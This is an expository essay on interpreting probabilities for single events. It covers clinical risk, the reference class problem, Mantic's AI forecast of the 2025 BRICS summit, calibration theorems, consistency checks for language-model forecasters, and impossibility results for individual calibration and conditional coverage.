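In 2020 Jonathan Fuller, a philosopher of medicine, considered this question from the doctor's side. In his example, 3 per cent of a population had a heart attack within ten years, but it doesn't follow that each member had a 3 per cent propensity to have one. Across common subgroups, the rate of heart attack or stroke runs from under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent, and if determinism is true, every propensity may have been 0 or 1. Fuller therefore reads the probability as the doctor's credence about the patient. A doctor who knows only the population's rate can reasonably have a credence of 3 per cent, whatever the patient's propensity is. Another advantage, in Fuller's view, is that credences leave room for clinical experience.

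Devanesan accepts the case in which the doctor knows only the rate, but says that doctors are rarely in that position. The patient may also be a smoker, a diabetic or an athlete, and the doctor then has several rates but none for the combination, as Alfred's judge did. He gives the example of two drugs whose separate effects are known. Together, their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm, and he thinks a doctor without evidence about how the drugs interact has no credence she could rationally adopt. Calling her guess "clinical judgement" would only hide the lack of evidence.

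This seems right as a criticism of Fuller, who explains what kind of thing the 3 per cent is but not how to revise it for a smoker. The claim about the two drugs is harder to accept. A doctor who has to treat the patient today must act on some view of the risk, even a vague one, and Devanesan grants that people form reasonably accurate credences from mixed evidence all the time. He proposes building a causal model of the case, using it to estimate the patient's propensity, and setting the credence to match. Dawid would reply that there is no such propensity to estimate. And if the doctor has no evidence about how the drugs interact, a causal model won't supply it.

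### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, tries to do without both propensities and credences. He treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. The method has two steps. The user first makes an abstraction $x$, a description that leaves out most of what is true of the case, and then applies a predictor, a function $p$ that returns a number $p(x, A)$ for an event $A$. Jolie's doctors described her as a woman with a certain mutation, and their predictor was in effect a look-up table. Other doctors could have described her differently, or used another table for the same description.

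Höltgen applies this even to dice and roulette, where probabilities seem most objective. A gambler who gives each face of a fair eight-sided die a probability of 1/8 ignores how the croupier throws it. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds do, by using information that other gamblers left out. On this view, a probability is never a property of the event, and there is no true one to discover. It doesn't have to be anyone's belief either, since a simple machine could take measurements, compute a probability and act on it.

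If probabilities are constructed, one may ask why anybody should act on them. Höltgen's answer is calibration, which he defines more broadly than most researchers do. Predictions $p_1, \dots, p_d$ are calibrated on a finite set of $d$ events if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. In words, the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. The predictions in the set need not be equal, and the series need not be endless, as it is in Dawid's theorem.

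He illustrates the use of this with umbrellas. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 1, being caught without one in the rain has a loss of 3, and the other two outcomes have no loss. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $1 - p$ with the umbrella and $3p$ without it, so carrying it is better whenever $p$ is above 0.25. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 on each of ten days, and it rains on four of them. Always carrying the umbrella gives a total loss of 6, one for each dry day, and never carrying it gives 12. These totals match the expected losses calculated from the forecasts, 10 × 0.6 and 10 × 1.2, though one can't tell from the forecasts which days will be wet.

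Höltgen proves more generally that if predictions are calibrated within each set of outcomes that a person values equally, the total value she expects is the total she will get. Maximizing expected value is then a good policy because of its results, at least for someone who cares about the total. This also explains why people usually ask for calibration separately at each level of confidence. If costs are the same every day, this lets everyone choose a threshold that suits their own costs and correctly predict the total they will get.

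The account needs some reason to expect calibration in the future, and Höltgen offers a theorem about samples. If a method's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore fair evidence about the whole population, if nothing made the sample unrepresentative. Höltgen acknowledges that applying this to next year's patients also requires assuming that they belong to the same population.

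Höltgen answers Dawid's question by saying that Jolie was right to call 87 per cent her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on her doctors' method. He also says that the reference class problem is not really a problem, since one can choose whichever method is likely to be calibrated on the sets one cares about.

### A decision made once

Consider a patient with the mutation who must decide whether to have the operation. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that it removes the risk entirely, and that she regards the cancer as one and a half times as bad as the operation. If the operation costs her 1, going without it has an expected cost of $1.5p$, so she should have it if $p$ is above 2/3. One table gives 0.87 for all carriers. Another gives 0.55 for carriers with no affected relatives, and she is one of those. (The figure of 0.55 is invented.)

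| For 100 women, if the table is calibrated for them | Total cost if all have the operation | Total cost if none do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability 0.87 | 100 | 130.5 |
| Probability 0.55 | 100 | 82.5 |

The two tables lead to opposite decisions. If she thought the cancer four times as bad as the operation, her threshold would be 0.25, and both tables would favor surgery. The choice of reference class therefore matters only when her threshold falls between the two rates.

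Höltgen's advice works well for a surgeon who sees hundreds of carriers. If the second table is calibrated for carriers with no affected relatives, and they share this patient's values, the surgeon will do less harm in total by using it for them. The patient, however, will lose 1 if she has the operation. Without it, her expected loss is 0.825, but her actual loss will be either 0 or 1.5. Höltgen's proof requires calibration on a set of equally valued outcomes, and she may never make another decision that belongs in the same set as this one. A set of one prediction is calibrated only if the prediction was 0 or 1 and turned out right.

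Höltgen writes that calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for when choosing a treatment for breast cancer, but he still thinks that a good past record gives some reason to rely on a single prediction. His theorem about samples can hardly be that reason, because the bound in the example above rises from 0.4 per cent to 98.9 per cent for a sample of one, which rules out almost nothing. A better and simpler argument is that if 87 of every 100 carriers develop the cancer, then 87 of every 100 ways of picking one carrier result in a woman who develops it. But this treats the patient as a random pick from all carriers, and she could equally be treated as a random pick from those with no affected relatives. This is the reference class problem again, and "the sets one cares about" can't solve it for someone who cares about one case.

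He also suggests that people should be more cautious in such decisions, and he models caution with ranges. A range of 0.55 to 0.87 counts as calibrated for 100 women if between 55 and 87 of them develop the cancer. A cautious patient could compare the loss from the operation, 1, with the highest expected loss without it, 1.305, and choose surgery. That may be sensible, but calibration doesn't support it here either, because the number of cancers in her case will be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.55 and 0.87.

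Höltgen's main answer is that we should judge policies rather than single acts. The patient would then ask which rule is best for women in her position, and follow it. He cites Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that someone with only a few trials can reason logically about probability only if she cares about the whole community and not just her own fate. A patient who cares about all the women facing this choice has a good reason to follow the rule that does them the least harm overall. If she cares mainly about herself, she can still follow it, but the total harm to the other women doesn't show that she will be better off.

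## An AI forecast of an event that happens once

BRICS is a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated the probability that the group would invite a new country to join at its 17th summit, in Rio de Janeiro. The question, Metaculus' *Will a new country be invited to BRICS* (2025), opened on 26 May and closed on 5 July, the day before the summit. BRICS did not invite a new country, so the answer was No.

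Mantic, a London start-up with an AI forecasting system, kept its probability at about 20 per cent throughout. Mantic's *The world's most accurate AI predictions* gives extracts from the system's reasoning. Companies choose flattering examples for their websites, so this example is poor evidence of the system's accuracy, but the extracts show which past events the system used in its forecast.

### Choosing a base rate

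Forecasters call the frequency of an event in a reference class its base rate. Mantic's system counted 16 BRICS summits since 2009 and found invitations in 2010 and 2023, a rate of 12.5 per cent. According to the extracts, BRICS had also just grown, Brazil and other key members wanted to consolidate before growing again, and a new "partner country" status gave applicants an alternative to membership. These facts seem to make an invitation less likely than the base rate, yet the forecast was above 12.5 per cent, and the extracts give no reason for this.

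The same history supports several other base rates. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate, calculated as if the summits were independent trials.

| Class | Invitations | Rate (%) | Interval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All summits, 2009–2024 | 2 of 16 | 12.5 | 1.6–38.3 |
| The two latest summits | 1 of 2 | 50 | 1.3–98.7 |
| First summit after an invitation | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0–84.2 |
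| Summits in Brazil | 1 of 3 | 33 | 0.8–90.6 |

One could defend the 50 per cent by arguing that BRICS had become a different kind of group. Patrick and Hogan (2025) describe how it welcomed four new members at its October 2024 summit, admitted Indonesia in January 2025 and named nine partner countries. Mantic reports that the Metaculus community forecast was near 70 per cent for much of June because of this expansion, and dropped sharply when a commenter found evidence that Brazil opposed new invitations. The community forecast was 5 per cent at one point while the question was open, and it finished at 2 per cent.

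Even the count of two is open to dispute, because South Africa received its invitation in December 2010, eight months after that year's summit in Brasília. The question was about an invitation at the summit, so a strict count gives 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, and none in three for summits held in Brazil.

A forecaster can also calculate a base rate from past forecasting questions instead of past summits. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic on Thinking Machines' website, reports that 18.8 per cent of the comparable questions in an early 2025 Metaculus tournament resolved as Yes. Metaculus puts the share on its main site at about 30 per cent. These rates reflect that people tend to ask about changes that don't happen, and have nothing to do with BRICS.

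The guest post also describes how Mantic's system, as of March 2026, turns such material into a probability. Search agents collect information, and a language model then sets out several scenarios, gives each one a weight and estimates when the event would happen in it. In an invented example, the model gives a weight of 0.3 to a scenario in which the members want to expand, with a 0.5 probability of an invitation in Rio, and a weight of 0.7 to one in which they want to consolidate, with a 0.07 probability. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07, or about 20 per cent. Base rates can inform each number, but a person or a model still has to judge how much weight each scenario deserves.

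Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* compares professional forecasters and AI systems on whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals gave a 78 per cent chance, relying on his attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump. The AI systems gave more weight to the lack of any announced plan and said 20 per cent. Musk didn't attend. The professionals also gave a 6 per cent chance that youth unemployment in China would be above 18 per cent in August 2024, because they expected it to follow its usual seasonal decline. The AI systems gave 62 per cent, and the figure was above 18. Past patterns misled the professionals in both cases, but Metaculus picked these questions because the two groups' forecasts were so far apart, which means they don't show that base rates are a bad guide in general.

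The outcome in Rio is weak evidence of which BRICS forecast was best. A No gives Mantic's 20 per cent forecast a Brier score of 0.04 and the community's final 2 per cent forecast a score of 0.0004, but the likelihood ratio favours 2 per cent over 20 per cent by only 49 to 40.

### Kyburg on unique events

The philosopher Henry Kyburg argues in *Objective Probability* (2013) that all events are unique and that all events belong to kinds. He rejects the distinction between unique and repeatable events, which some theorists would use to argue that the summit's base rates are irrelevant. On their view, frequencies apply to repeatable events such as coin tosses, and people have only their credences about anything else, including the summit.

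Any particular coin toss happens only once. With exact measurements of the coin's motion, one could presumably predict how it would land. People still treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned which differences between tosses they can ignore. Kyburg then considers whether his friend Sam will be at home tonight. This depends on circumstances such as whether there is a good Western in town or a chemistry exam tomorrow. But someone who has known Sam for years has some idea of how often he goes out on weeknights. That knowledge is less precise than knowledge about coins, but Kyburg thinks this is no excuse for "guessing wildly".

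Kyburg also gives a rule for getting from frequencies to a single case. He starts with every class that the case is known to belong to and that has a known rate. Whenever two classes have different rates, he removes both, unless one lies inside the other, in which case he removes only the larger. The remaining rate is the probability. This is close to Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and Kyburg acknowledges that his rule can leave no rate at all.

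This happens with BRICS. The two latest summits are part of the class of all summits, so their rate of 50 per cent replaces the 12.5 per cent for all summits. But their rate also conflicts with the rate for summits in Brazil, and neither of those classes contains the other, so no row of the table is left to use.

Kyburg's remedy is to use intervals instead of exact rates, and to count two intervals as conflicting only if neither contains the other. The interval for all summits, 1.6 to 38.3 per cent, lies inside each of the other three, so it conflicts with none of them and survives. The other three conflict with one another and drop out. The rule then gives a probability between about 2 and 38 per cent, which is compatible with both Mantic's forecast and the community's final one. This result is also fragile. If one leaves out the invitation of December 2010, the interval for all summits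 becomes 0.2 to 30.2 per cent, which conflicts with the interval for the two latest, and again nothing survives. (Kyburg calls this version limited too, and his fuller definition of 1983 allows more exceptions.)

Kyburg seems right that the Rio summit differs from a coin toss only in degree. Forecasters had plenty of relevant frequencies, and ignoring them would have been a mistake. But calling the summit repeatable doesn't help much in choosing a probability, because there were only 16 earlier summits and no agreed way of dividing them into classes. The strongest evidence was Brazil's reluctance to invite anyone, and no class in the table shows how often a BRICS host with that attitude has invited a new member anyway.

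### Calibration when every question is different

A forecaster can be calibrated across events that don't resemble one another. The events they gave a 20 per cent chance can include a summit, a bank licence and an election, as long as about a fifth of them happen. Mantic similarly trains a model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", using the Brier score as the reward.

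In 1982 Philip Dawid proved a theorem about forecasts of this kind. Suppose a forecaster is coherent, meaning that her credences obey the rules of probability and that she updates them by conditioning on what she learns. She forecasts events one after another and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Let $p_i$ be her forecast for event $i$ and $y_i$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Someone then selects some of the events, using only information available before each outcome. Let $s_i$ be 1 for the selected events and 0 for the rest. If the selection never runs out, she must be certain that

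$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

One possible selection is all the events to which she gives a probability between 19 and 21 per cent. The theorem implies that she is certain that about 20 per cent of them will happen in the long run. This is because her own expectation of the error $y_i - p_i$ is zero for every event, whatever has happened before, even though individual errors can be large.

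The assumption that she learns each outcome before the next forecast matters in practice. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 per cent to ten questions that all depend on who wins one election. If the questions are open at the same time, she will be right about all ten or none of them, not seven, even if her forecasts are perfectly coherent. Metaculus adjusted the weight of some questions in its spring 2026 tournament because their outcomes might be related.

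Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for coherence. A coherent forecaster must be certain that she will be calibrated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will be. Suppose she is certain that a coin has a 0.7 probability of landing heads on every toss, but it lands heads half the time. She will forecast 0.7 forever and never be calibrated. Her credences gave that outcome a probability of zero, so she can't learn from the failure by updating them.

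David Oakes showed in 1985 that no method, however clever, is calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid gave a simple example in a comment on his paper. An adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. The frequency of rain is then 100 per cent on days when the forecaster says 40 per cent, and zero on days when she says 60 per cent. Whatever she says, her calibration error is at least 0.5.

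If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out its forecasts in advance, rather than reacting to each one, and write down the entire sequence of wet and dry days that defeats it. Real weather is unlikely to follow such a sequence, but its existence shows that calibration can't be guaranteed without some assumption about the world, at least for a forecaster whose next number is predictable.

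### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated despite the adversary if she chooses her number partly at random. The adversary may know her method and everything that has happened so far, but has to fix tomorrow's weather before she makes her random choice. She can then get as close to calibration as she likes, with a probability as near to 1 as she likes, on any sequence, even if she knows nothing about weather.

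Foster published a simpler method in 1999. The forecaster chooses among ten ranges, 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on, and records how often it rains on the days she announces each one. If she hasn't used a range yet, or if the frequency of rain on its days lies inside it, she announces that range. Otherwise every range has had either too much rain or too little. The lowest range can't have had too little and the highest can't have had too much, so there must be two neighbouring ranges of which the lower has had too much and the higher too little. She picks one of these two at random.

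Suppose they are 30 to 40 per cent and 40 to 50 per cent. The days in the lower range have had 6 more rainy days than a rate of 40 per cent allows, and those in the higher range have had 3 fewer than it requires. She announces the lower range with probability 1/3 and the higher one with probability 2/3. If it rains, the excess in the lower range would grow by 0.6, while the shortfall in the higher range would shrink by 0.6. She weighs each error by its current size, and the expected effects cancel:

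$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times 0.6 \;-\; \tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 \times 0.6 = 0.$$

If it stays dry, the signs reverse and 0.4 replaces 0.6, so the sum is zero again. The sum is zero whatever the weather, so the adversary can't use the weather to increase her errors systematically. More precisely, the sum of the squared errors grows by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days, the expected calibration error beyond the edges of the ranges is at most $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}$, or about 0.03. Reporting the midpoint of each range adds at most 0.05.

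Suppose someone applies this method to Metaculus questions, one at a time. Its forecast for the Rio summit would depend on a random choice and on how earlier questions about banks and elections turned out. It would use no information about BRICS, yet its forecasts would be nearly calibrated in the long run. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a randomizing forecaster can also pass stricter tests, staying calibrated on many sub-series at once for a very broad family of rules for selecting the sub-series.

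Calibration alone therefore gives almost no reason to think that a forecaster's 20 per cent reflects anything about the event in question. Nobody suspects Mantic of using Foster's method, but milder versions of it are common. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, includes some expert forecasts that have been corrected for pessimism. Such a correction may well improve calibration, but it adds no information about any particular event.

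A reader should also ask whether the forecaster can tell events that will happen from those that won't. There is good evidence that AI systems can. The guest post on Mantic's training uses a score on which always forecasting 50 per cent gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Always forecasting 18.8 per cent gets 22.3. A language model with Mantic's research and tools got 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, so it must have used information that distinguishes one question from another. In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten AI systems came so close to a team of ten professionals that Metaculus couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the difference. Mantic's system finished fourth among 173.

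These scores are still averages. They support trusting Mantic's 20 per cent more than a forecast from Foster's method, because Mantic's forecasts usually reflect some information about the question. A reader has to examine the reasons given for this forecast to judge how much information it reflects.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can also test forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, by asking the system related questions. If a system gives 20 per cent to an invitation in Rio and 90 per cent to no invitation, at least one number is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten such tests from the rules of probability, including one that compares forecasts across rewordings of the same question.

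They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could make from it with no risk. The forecaster's probabilities serve as the opening prices in a market that pays a trader for moving a price towards the truth. For a question with probability $a$ and its negation with probability $b$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2 \log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.6, the trader can move the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earn 0.01 whichever way the question resolves. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check and allow smaller ones, since small differences between runs are normal. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but the profit is 0.057, almost six times as large, because an error of the same size matters more near 0 or 1.

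The researchers tested 2024 models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, on questions from two forecasting websites and on others generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. Most models answered 500 sets of related questions for each check. The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means the less consistent models were also less accurate. In each pair of figures, the first is for the website questions and the second is for the news questions.

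| Requirement | Correlation with Brier score | Checks o1-mini failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60, −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 0.51, 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| P, times Q given P, equals P and Q together | 0.92, 0.71 | 41%, 66% |

Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, often failed these checks. Across all ten checks, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier scores was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, though for P and not-P it was negative on the news questions. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not much lower. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

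A system can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One system asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they fit together. It improved on the checks it was adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Even a forecaster who says 50 per cent to everything, including conditional questions, passes seven of the ten checks. The other three require products or sums that a constant answer can't satisfy. For instance, if one event has a probability of 0.5, and a second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, the probability of both is 0.25, not 0.5. Two of those three checks use conditional probabilities in this way, and they had the highest correlations with accuracy in both sets of questions. That makes sense if a model needs some understanding of how events depend on each other to pass them.

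Checks like these are most useful for events far in the future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers can compare models years before the answers are known.

One useful check on the Rio summit forecast would have been to ask about Brazil's support. Suppose a system gives a 10 per cent probability that Brazil will support an invitation, and puts the probability of an invitation at 60 per cent if Brazil supports it and 3 per cent if not. The overall probability of an invitation must then be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 9 per cent. If the system also gives 20 per cent for an invitation, its forecasts are inconsistent, and a user could find this out before the summit. The inconsistency doesn't show which number to change, because either lowering the 20 per cent to 9 or raising the 3 per cent to about 16 would remove it.

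## Why no test can confirm every single confidence

An auditor has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their correct answers. A model answers "yes" to every question with 70 per cent confidence, and 700 of its answers are right. The auditor can report that the model is well calibrated on these questions. But suppose a hospital wants the auditor to certify that 70 per cent was the right confidence for each question. This stronger requirement is called individual calibration, and the auditor can't certify it, however many questions there are, without assumptions that the answers can't confirm.

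### Two worlds with the same data

In the first world, every question has a 0.7 chance of "yes", as if someone tossed a weighted coin whenever the auditor looked up an answer. In the second world, every answer is fixed, because someone has already tossed the same coin once for each question and written the results in a book. About 70 per cent of the answers in the book are "yes".

If the auditor never looks up a question twice, the two worlds produce the same data with the same probabilities. Each answer comes from one toss, whether that toss happened a moment ago or last year. More questions or a cleverer test therefore won't distinguish the two worlds.

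Yet a confidence of 0.7 is right for every question in the first world and wrong for every question in the second, where the correct figure is always 1 or 0. In the second world the model is off by 0.3 on 70 per cent of the questions and by 0.7 on the rest, an average of 0.42. Its Brier score is 0.21 in both worlds. Someone who had read the book could score 0 in the second world, while nobody can expect to beat 0.21 in the first. But an auditor who looks for a better forecaster and finds none hasn't proved that there can't be one.

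In an intermediate case, half of the questions might have a 0.9 chance of "yes" and the other half 0.5, with nothing in the wording to tell them apart. Imrey and Dawid made the same point about offenders. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) assumes that Nature picks a probability for each person and then draws the outcome. Even then, the outcomes alone can't show whether Nature's probabilities are all 0 or 1.

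The auditor can still find faults. If only 400 of the 1,000 answers had been right, a confidence of 70 per cent would have been too high on average. So a test can show that some of the confidences are wrong, but it can't show that every one is right.

### A theorem about forecasts of a number

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove a version of this in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* for forecasts of a number, such as a compound's boiling point. The forecaster gives a probability distribution for each input $x$, and $h[x](y)$ is the probability it gives to outcomes no higher than $y$. If the forecast gives a 30 per cent probability to a boiling point of 80 °C or less, and the compound boils at 80 °C, then $h[x](y)$ is 0.3.

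Suppose the forecast matches the true distribution of the outcome $Y$. The outcome then falls below the forecast's 10 per cent point 10 per cent of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. This means that $h[x](Y)$ is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues measure the error on an input by how far $h[x](Y)$ is from this uniform distribution:

$$\text{err}(x) = \int_0^1 \bigl|F_x(r) - r\bigr|\,dr,$$

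where $F_x(r)$ is the probability that $h[x](Y)$ is at most $r$. A forecaster is approximately individually calibrated if this error is at most $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of the inputs.

Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

- The forecaster is deterministic, so it always gives the same forecast for the same input.
- The outcome is a number from a continuous range, which statisticians call a regression target.
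- No single input has a positive probability of being drawn, so a sample never contains the same input twice.

Take any test that examines a forecaster and a finite sample and returns a pass or a fail. If the forecaster passes with probability $\kappa$ in one world, there is another world in which it passes with probability at least $\kappa$, even though its error is at least 1/4 on every input. So if a forecaster that is perfect in one world has a 95 per cent chance of passing there, it has at least that chance in a world where it is off by at least 1/4 on every input.

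The proof, in Appendix B.1, uses the book from the second world. For each input, one draws a single outcome $g(x)$ from the true distribution and fixes it for good. Because no input repeats, filling in the book first and sampling afterwards gives the same distribution of data as sampling from the original world. The pass rate, averaged over all possible books, must then be $\kappa$:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{g}\bigl[\Pr(\text{pass} \mid g)\bigr].$$

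The pass rates can't all be below their own average, so at least one book has a pass rate of $\kappa$ or more.

The 1/4 comes from the fact that each outcome in the book is fixed. For a given input, $h[x](Y)$ is then always the same number $c$, so $F_x$ is 0 below $c$ and 1 from $c$ upwards. The error is

$$\int_0^c r\,dr + \int_c^1 (1-r)\,dr = \frac{c^2}{2} + \frac{(1-c)^2}{2}.$$

This error is smallest at $c = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 when $c$ is 0 or 1. Even a forecast whose median is the fixed outcome has an error of 1/4, because it spreads probability over values that can't occur. Zhao and colleagues add that a little random variation in the outcomes would not change the conclusion.

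The argument is sound apart from a technical gap. Drawing a separate outcome for each of infinitely many inputs usually produces a function too irregular to define a probability distribution. We can fix this by dividing the inputs into $M$ cells of equal probability and drawing one random percentile per cell. Each input in the cell then gets the outcome at that percentile of its own outcome distribution. The chance that two of $n$ sampled inputs share a cell is at most $n^2/2M$, and the pass rate falls by no more than this. With 1,000 inputs and a billion cells, it falls by at most 0.0005.

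Therefore, no training method can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster without further assumptions, because the guarantee would itself be a test. Models can still learn useful degrees of confidence from answers marked right or wrong. For example, training a model to minimize the Brier score can teach it to be less confident about chemistry than about history, but training this way can't prove that the model's confidence is right for each chemistry question.

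Zhao and colleagues similarly prove that no test can confirm that a deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every large group of inputs. In the second world, the questions whose answer is "yes" make up 70 per cent of all questions, and the right confidence for that group is 1, but the auditor can't tell which questions outside the sample belong to it. Multicalibration avoids this difficulty by requiring calibration only on groups chosen in advance.

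Alvaro Sandroni proved a related theorem in 2003 about testing forecasters on a sequence of events. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that if a test is guaranteed to pass an expert who knows every true probability, then a forecaster without this knowledge can also pass it, whatever happens. A test that compares two forecasters, however, can sometimes identify which one is the expert.

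### An interval for one question's probability

The bound of 1/4 doesn't carry over to yes-or-no questions, because in the second world a model that happened to say 1 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no" would have no error. For yes-or-no questions, Barber (2020) asks in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* whether someone in the auditor's position could at least give a range for a new question's probability.

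Let $\pi(X)$ be the probability of "yes" for a new question $X$, and let $C(X)$ be an interval calculated from the auditor's data. Barber requires that

$$\Pr\bigl[\pi(X) \in C(X)\bigr] \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every possible distribution of questions and answers.}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the interval must contain the question's true probability at least 90 per cent of the time. This is a fairly weak requirement, because it only has to hold on average over new questions, not for each one.

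Barber proves that if questions never repeat, any such interval must also contain the answer, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", at least 90 per cent of the time. This is because the auditor must use the same method in both worlds, and in the second world a question's answer and its probability are the same number.

She then calculates how long the interval must be. Suppose every question has the same probability of "yes", and let $m$ be the smaller of that probability and 1 minus it. The average length of the interval is at least

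$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2m} \;\text{ if } \alpha < m, \qquad \frac{m}{2\alpha} \;\text{ if } m \le \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

| True probability of "yes" for every question | Minimum average length at 90 per cent coverage |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

The number of questions in the auditor's sample doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can't reduce these lengths. By contrast, 10,000 questions are enough to estimate the overall share of "yes" answers with an interval about 0.015 long.

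To derive the figure of 0.83, let $f(s)$ be the probability that the interval contains the number $s$. Any world in which the questions' probabilities average 0.7 could have produced the same data, so $f$ must average at least 0.9 in every such world. The choice that gives the shortest intervals on average is $f(s) = 2/3 + s/3$, which averages exactly 0.9 whenever $s$ averages 0.7. The average length of the interval is the area under $f$, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. The auditor would report the whole range from 0 to 1 for two questions in three, and a range from a random starting point up to 1 for the others. This is hardly better than reporting the whole range for nine questions in ten and nothing for the tenth, which gives an average length of 0.9.

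Barber also gives a procedure that always meets the coverage requirement. If some method can estimate the probabilities accurately, the procedure approaches the minimum length as the data grow, so her lower bound can't be much improved.

The interval for a probability of 0.99 is short, and so looks more useful, only because a 90 per cent interval may miss one question in ten. In the second world, just one answer in a hundred is "no", so the interval can stay close to 1 and miss every question with that answer, which are the questions on which a user most needs a warning.

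### Coverage for each patient

The popular method called conformal prediction is also subject to these limits, even though its guarantees hold for any distribution of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe its simplest version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The method fits a model to half of the data and records the size of the model's errors on the other half. If there are 99 of these errors and the goal is 95 per cent coverage, it takes the 95th smallest, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction to get an interval. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the interval contains the outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is very poor, though the intervals will then be long.

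The guarantee is again an average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug should lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could be right for 95 per cent of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25. The patient would prefer statements that are right for 95 per cent of people with exactly her characteristics, which is called conditional coverage. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that a method that guarantees this for every distribution must give intervals of infinite average length, except for patients whose exact characteristics can recur.

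Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95 per cent coverage in every group that contains at least 10 per cent of patients. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group with 10 per cent of the patients, that group's miss rate would be only 5 per cent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better when no two patients have exactly the same characteristics.

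How much longer the intervals must be depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, a 99.5 per cent interval is 43 per cent longer than a 95 per cent interval. For groups as small as 1 per cent of patients, the increase is 78 per cent. A doctor might accept that for blood pressure, though the increase is larger when extreme errors are more common. A yes-or-no question leaves much less room for compromise, because the only way to widen a prediction of "yes" is to predict "yes or no".

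Restricting the groups, for example to fixed age bands or to patients who resemble each other, gives better results. Barber and colleagues describe a method that finds every permitted group that is large enough and includes the patient, then uses the longest interval any of them requires. Whether this is practical depends on how flexible the groups are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of patients that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups can divide almost any set of $2n+2$ patients in every possible way, where $n$ is the number of cases in the data, no method can improve much on the easy solution. If the VC dimension is far smaller than $n$, useful intervals are possible.

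More recent work has not removed the basic limit. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) starts from the result that strict conditional coverage is impossible and describes several lines of research on weaker versions of conditional coverage.

### Forecasts that are partly random

Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes a deterministic forecaster, and they show that its conclusion need not hold for a forecaster that uses random numbers. Suppose a compound boils at 80 °C. If the median of the forecast is always 75 °C, the true value is above the median every time. A randomized forecaster could give a median of 75 °C half the time and 85 °C the other half, so the true value would be above the median half the time. If the other percentiles behave in the same way, the forecaster is individually calibrated for this compound.

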